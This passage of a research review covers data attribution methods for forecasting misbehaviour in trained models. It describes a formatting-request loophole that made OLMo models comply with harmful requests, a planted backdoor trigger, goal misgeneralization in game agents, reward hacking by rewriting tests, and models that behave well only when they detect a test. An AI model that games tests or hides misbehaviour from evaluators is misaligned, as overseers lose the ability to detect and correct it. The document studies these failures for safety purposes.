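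Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment without machine-written text. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted ones caused more. The two studies used different models and tests, but the chemistry result makes the question-and-answer format a more likely explanation.

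### A behaviour nobody had named

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri did not start with a trait. They looked for whatever had changed while OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the OLMo family, was learning from human-style preferences. This stage used 378,341 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and training made the accepted response more probable relative to the other. Their search works as follows:

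1. Give ordinary user prompts to the model from before this stage and to the model from after it.
2. For each prompt, run both responses through the earlier model and subtract its average activations for the old response from those for the new one.
3. For each preference pair, subtract the average activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one.
4. Compute the cosine between every prompt's difference and every pair's difference.
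5. Group prompts and pairs that have similar patterns of cosines, and read the groups.

A high cosine means that a preference pair encourages the kind of change that occurred on that prompt. Computing the cosine requires no gradients or Hessian, so it measures similarity rather than estimating what retraining would do. Xiao and Aranguri clustered small random samples, such as 350 prompts and 350 pairs, rather than the whole dataset. Similar clusters appeared in other samples.

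In one cluster, the model had learned to put headings in bold, and in another, it had begun to give longer replies to greetings. A more worrying cluster contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the earlier model had refused and the later model obeyed. In the matching preference pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused it.

Xiao and Aranguri examined this cluster and found that the later model refused certain harmful requests on their own but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting request, such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 such prompts, 7.63 per cent of its responses were harmful, and a version with 32 billion parameters complied about 25 per cent of the time. The earlier model almost never complied, with or without the formatting request. The behaviour arose unintentionally from preference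 data that another language model had graded automatically. Standard safety tests could miss it because they usually contain harmful requests without such additions.

To find the data responsible, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, averaged their activation differences and ranked all 378,341 pairs by similarity to the average. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs, or switched their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the preference training. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses afterwards.

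| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity ratings by a language model | 3.48 | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| Activation similarity | 5.13 | 2.86 | 1.66 |

Removing 30,000 pairs selected by activation similarity reduced harmful responses by about 63 per cent, and switching the same pairs reduced them by 78 per cent. These results confirm that many of the selected pairs contributed to the behaviour. But switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate of harmful responses to 4.96 per cent, so part of the larger reduction may have come from switching itself. Toxicity ratings and gradient similarity worked better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. Activation similarity cost about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $500 for the toxicity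 ratings.

This is the clearest case of discovery in a language model trained in the usual way. Nobody had specified the behaviour, and a person recognized it from the clusters. But the search needed responses from the trained model, and some of the sampled prompts had already triggered the behaviour, so it did not forecast what training would do.

It might also have worked, and been simpler, to read the prompts that the earlier model refused and the later one answered, without looking at the training data. Xiao and Aranguri compared several ways of ranking the data but did not compare clustering with this kind of search. Clustering did show the flawed preference pairs next to the changed responses, which suggested both a cause and a remedy.

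The researchers also tested prompts outside the cluster and found that other harmless additions, such as asking for a response in formal English, had a similar effect. When they applied the method to OLMo 3, one cluster pointed to harmful role-play. The rate of harmful responses to the prompts in that cluster had risen from 39.3 to 70.0 per cent during preference training.

*Concept Influence*, by Kowal and colleagues, reports a related search for a planted trigger. They trained a toy language model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile text when a prompt contained a deployment tag. Without using any knowledge of the trigger, they then looked for internal features that had appeared only through this training. The best features ranked the poisoned examples well above the others, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946. This search relied on the original model and a clean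 dataset for comparison, while the methods for image classifiers used only the poisoned dataset.

### Forecasts made before fine-tuning

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues score training data before fine-tuning begins. Their method also uses a direction v for a trait. For training example m, with prompt xₘ and answer yₘ, the score is

v · [a(xₘ, yₘ) − a(xₘ, y′ₘ)]

where y′ₘ is the answer the model would already give. The score is high if the answer in the data expresses the trait more strongly than the model's own answer does. According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues found strong correlations between such scores and the changes in behaviour after fine-tuning.

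*Concept Influence* derives this score by simplifying an influence function. If we ignore the Hessian, the effect of training example z on the trait at a new prompt x is roughly proportional to

vᵀ M(x, z) g(z)

Here g(z) is the direction in which training on z pushes the activations, and the matrix M(x, z) describes how much of this push carries over to x. M plays the same role as the tangent kernel, but for the activations in one layer. The simplification replaces M with the identity matrix and estimates g(z) from the difference between the two answers.

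Without M, the formula no longer depends on the new prompt. Suppose an example has a score of 0.6, and its effect carries over fully to medical questions but not at all to chess questions. The true effects are then proportional to 0.6 and 0, but the simplified formula gives 0.6 for both. The formula can therefore forecast that a trait will become stronger, but not on which prompts.

Kowal and colleagues found that this method was competitive with influence functions when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions. It was less reliable when the resemblance was weaker, as with mathematical mistakes and the evil trait. An even simpler version, which leaves out the model's own answer, sometimes failed completely to identify harmful examples in those cases. The methods that a developer can use before fine-tuning were thus weakest where the misbehaviour least resembled the training data,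 and this lack of resemblance is what makes emergent misalignment surprising.

The simpler version did well on real conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on human-written dialogues raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned it on only the 5 per cent of the data that the method ranked safest, the model reached the same 67 with an evil score of 0.8. The ranking came from the model before fine-tuning, so it successfully predicted misbehaviour in advance, though the amount of misbehaviour was small.

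In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied where misalignment spreads. They built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), then fine-tuned a separate model on harmful answers from each combination and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring was therefore more likely to misbehave when tutoring in finance than when summarizing medical texts.

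Even for the same task and subject, some prompts leave more room for a harmful but coherent answer than others. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate this as low, medium or high from the prompt alone. Prompts with higher ratings later had higher rates of misalignment. A developer could make such ratings before fine-tuning to decide which prompts to test first. The ratings don't use attribution or indicate whether a particular dataset will cause misalignment, but they provide some of the information about prompts that the trait score leaves out.

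Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a network's activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict its alignment score on that question afterwards. Their statistical model explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in scores on questions it had not seen, but they had to fit it to scores on other questions, measured after fine-tuning. The method could therefore help a developer extend the results of a limited test to thousands more questions, but it could not forecast the effect of a dataset that nobody had yet trained on.

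They also compared test prompts directly with the fine-tuning prompts. Where the activations overlapped more before fine-tuning, the changes during fine-tuning tended to be more similar, at least for activations at the last token of each prompt. M contains this kind of information, and developers can measure the overlap in advance. The training answers still determine the direction of the change, so a forecast would have to combine the overlap with a score for what the model learns from those answers.

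## Could a decomposition anticipate the pursuit of a wrong goal?

Emergent misalignment starts with harmful training examples, so a developer can search the data for them. But a system can learn a wrong goal from data with nothing wrong in it. In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

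### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

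Such an agent still runs into the coin quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, so a success rate near 60 per cent is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

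"Reach the end" is also ambiguous, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. The same training had therefore produced an actor that moved right and a critic that assigned high value to reaching the wall. A developer who analysed only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

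### Examples that fit both goals

In every training level, moving right leads to the coin. Pursuing either goal earns the same reward, so no level is evidence for one over the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels "distinguishing" when the intended goal and its rival require different behaviour. In two of its tasks, agents earned high rewards on the non-distinguishing levels under every training method, so those rewards did not reveal which goal the agents had learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general result that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

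The kernel, rather than the examples alone, determines which goal the network pursues. In the four-feature network, the signals c and d always agreed in training, and the size of the starting parameters determined which one the network followed when they conflicted.

Once that network fits its two examples exactly, the gradient of the loss on each is zero, so an influence function gives both a score of zero for every query. These scores are correct, because retraining with either example removed or given more weight produces the same network. A decomposition like Domingos's splits the output on the conflicting input equally between the two examples, whichever signal the network follows. Attribution to the existing data therefore cannot show which of the two goals the network has learned.

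Suppose we add one example with c = 1 and d = −1. Any network of this kind that fits all three examples will then follow c on inputs where the signals conflict if the new example's label is +1, and d if it is −1. Scores for hypothetical data can therefore be informative even when scores for the real data are not.

However, to calculate the new example's influence, we need the network's current error on it, and therefore the network's output, which already shows which signal the network follows. The score can still help to estimate how the correction would spread to other inputs, but the size of the score depends heavily on the damping constant, as in the six-neuron network.

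Such estimates would be useful because the amount of conflicting data an agent needs varies between tasks. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with them spread over only the rightmost fifth. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using the location as a cue until the cheese was placed across quite a large region.

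### Changing the rule without a conflict

A new example can also determine which signal the network follows, even when both signals point to the right label. Suppose we add an input to the four-feature data, with c twice as strong as before, d unchanged, and the label still +1. The network can fit this example along with the others only if it ignores c, so it will follow d when the signals conflict.

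In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) achieved something similar with small transformers, the type of network used in language models. The networks had to recognize correctly nested strings of brackets. The training data omitted incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((", so every training example fitted two rules, one that checks the nesting and one that only compares the counts. Accuracy on the omitted strings is 1 for a network that checks the nesting and 0 for one that only compares the counts.

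For each training string, Wang and Murfet estimated how giving it more weight would affect the local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly the loss constrains a solution's parameters. If two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower coefficient, and they assumed that gradient descent behaves similarly. Some strings were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. They estimated that giving these strings more weight would raise the coefficient much more for the nesting solution than for the counting solution, although both rules reject such strings.

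They then added more of these strings and trained 100 new networks. All of them learned to count, and the mean accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 0.310 with the original data to 0.004. When they instead added certain strings whose counts were almost equal, the mean accuracy rose to 0.497.

The researchers made these successful predictions about unfamiliar inputs using only training examples that fitted both rules. The result does not contradict the zero scores in the four-feature network, because an influence function describes how one finished solution would shift, while Wang and Murfet compared two solutions that training could reach.

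To make the comparison, however, they needed 30 networks with a wide range of accuracies on the omitted strings, so they had already observed both behaviours. The second intervention also worked in an unexpected way. They had meant the new strings to raise the coefficient for the counting solution, but the strings lowered the coefficients for both solutions, and lowered the one for the nesting solution more.

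*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) examines a similar ambiguity in English. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front, and in this sentence both are "does". According to the paper, the complexity of the training sentences determines which rule the model learns.

### Building inputs that separate the cues

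In the most promising proposal for using a kernel to anticipate the pursuit of a wrong goal, the developer lists the cues that could have earned the reward in training, builds inputs on which those cues conflict, and uses the trained kernel to compute how similar these inputs are to the training examples. This gives the right answer in the four-feature network if the starting parameters are small.

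Theory can sometimes suggest, before training, which cue a network will rely on. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave networks two cues that each predicted the label 90 per cent of the time. The networks relied more on the cue that was easier to extract, such as the colour of the larger of two objects in an image. An analysis of the neural tangent kernel for two-layer networks predicted this bias with ReLU units but not with linear ones. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also links shortcuts to the kernel's largest eigenvalues. But a forecast from the starting kernel can have the wrong sign, as it did for the four-feature network.

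But a developer who has built the inputs can run the model on them. In CoinRun, for example, anyone who thinks of moving the coin can watch where the agent goes.

A defender can answer that the hard part is knowing which inputs to build, since some cues are easy to miss, and that the training data may help. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently because it relied more on colour than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that an apparent preference for shape in this kind of task came from the arbitrary colour channel (the red, green or blue part of the image) that the agent used to detect its goal. A developer who considered only colour and shape as possible cues would have missed this.

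An agent can also learn a wrong goal that isn't a visual cue. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

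A kernel could help find such ambiguities without a list of cues. In the four-feature network at the start of training, 98 per cent of the squared length of the conflicting input's gradient lies outside the span of the training gradients. A developer could generate many realistic inputs and first test those whose gradients lie furthest outside that span. For CoinRun, the inputs could come from a level generator that places every object at random.

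The trained network would be less useful for this search. If the parameters start at 0.01, the share outside the span falls to 26 per cent by the end of training. The network has largely stopped using d, so an input with an unfamiliar combination of c and d has a gradient much like that of a training example. The more a network relies on one cue, the less this measure shows that the training data were consistent with both. The starting kernel is therefore better for finding ambiguous inputs, and the trained kernel for determining which cue the network follows. As with the rank gap, this search might not work in a large network.

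### Predicting preferences from earlier agents

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closest to forecasting a learned goal. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, some agents in one stage and others in two stages with different goals. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been goals, and recorded which object it reached first.

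The agents had fairly stable preferences. Brown and Young fitted one score per object for each agent, and could then predict the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the pairs they had not used for fitting. However, the scores came from the agents' own choices and not from their training histories.

To predict preferences from training, they used a table M of how similar the agents treat different features. If all values start at zero, training on an object with features a should give an object with features b the value

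V(b) = (1/τ) · (bᵀMa) / (aᵀMa)

where τ is a constant that limits how strongly the agents pursue their goal. This is kernel regression with a single training example, except that the kernel compares goals instead of individual inputs. Suppose a shared shape adds 3 to the similarity and a shared colour adds 1. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has three quarters of the red cross's value and a red ring has one quarter, so the agent should prefer the blue cross. A second training stage adjusts these values without erasing them.

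This method predicted the choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. It also worked when they fitted M only to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict the choices of agents trained in two. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured colour. Intuition about which cue an agent will favour is therefore unreliable.

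However, they fitted M to the choices of other agents in the same kind of test. The forecast therefore requires experience with similar agents and a list of relevant features. They trained only one agent per training history, so their results also do not show how much the preferences depend on the random start.

### When the agent makes its own training data

Attribution is also difficult in reinforcement learning because what an agent learns changes its later training data. If an agent learns to run right, its next batch of data contains more attempts at running right, so removing one early attempt would change both the later updates and the data for those updates. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe *A Snapshot of Influence* as the first study of attribution for this kind of training. They avoid the problem by scoring the data from each round separately. Near the end of training, most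 of their scores were close to zero and mainly noise, much as the scores vanish in the four-feature network.

*RL-IF* follows the influence across rounds. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some samples that seemed harmful within one round helped the agent in the long run. For two simulated robots, the method's linear datamodeling scores were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Including the effect on later data hardly changed the results, but the test covered only two rounds, so such effects had little time to build up. The queries also concerned the agent's ordinary performance, not its behaviour in a changed environment.

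Researchers have forecast reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in its reward, for instance by writing its own test function so that wrong code passes. Unlike an agent that misses the moved coin, a model that does this scores well on the reward it was trained on. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator that learns from earlier training runs how reward for a behaviour on one prompt affects the model's behaviour on other prompts. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted when hacks would make up at least half of the attempts by a model with 4 billion. Across eight training recipes, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85.

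The simulator also helped Deng and colleagues choose the order of the training prompts. In real training runs, hacking became dominant an average of 96.6 per cent later with the chosen orders than with four standard ones. But they already knew the loophole, had a detector for it, and used runs in which the hack had occurred. They predicted when a known behaviour would take over, on prompts from the same collection.

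No published study appears to have used attribution to predict a case of goal misgeneralization or a reward hack before anyone had observed it.

### A model that recognizes the test

All these proposals assume that a model behaves on the developer's inputs as it would in real use. A model that has learned to behave well only when it detects a test would violate this assumption. If the developer's inputs look artificial, the model will follow the intended goal on all of them, and running it will reveal nothing wrong. A kernel or an influence score computed on the same inputs would also miss the problem, because it describes the model's behaviour on those inputs.

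Two goals can also fit the same data when every training episode contains signs of a test, because "behave well" and "behave well during tests" then earn the same reward. To tell the goals apart, the developer needs an input without those signs, but may not know what the signs are. Attribution might help find texts that could have taught the model to recognize tests, and the developer could then make the tests more realistic. That would still not show how the model behaves when it detects no test.
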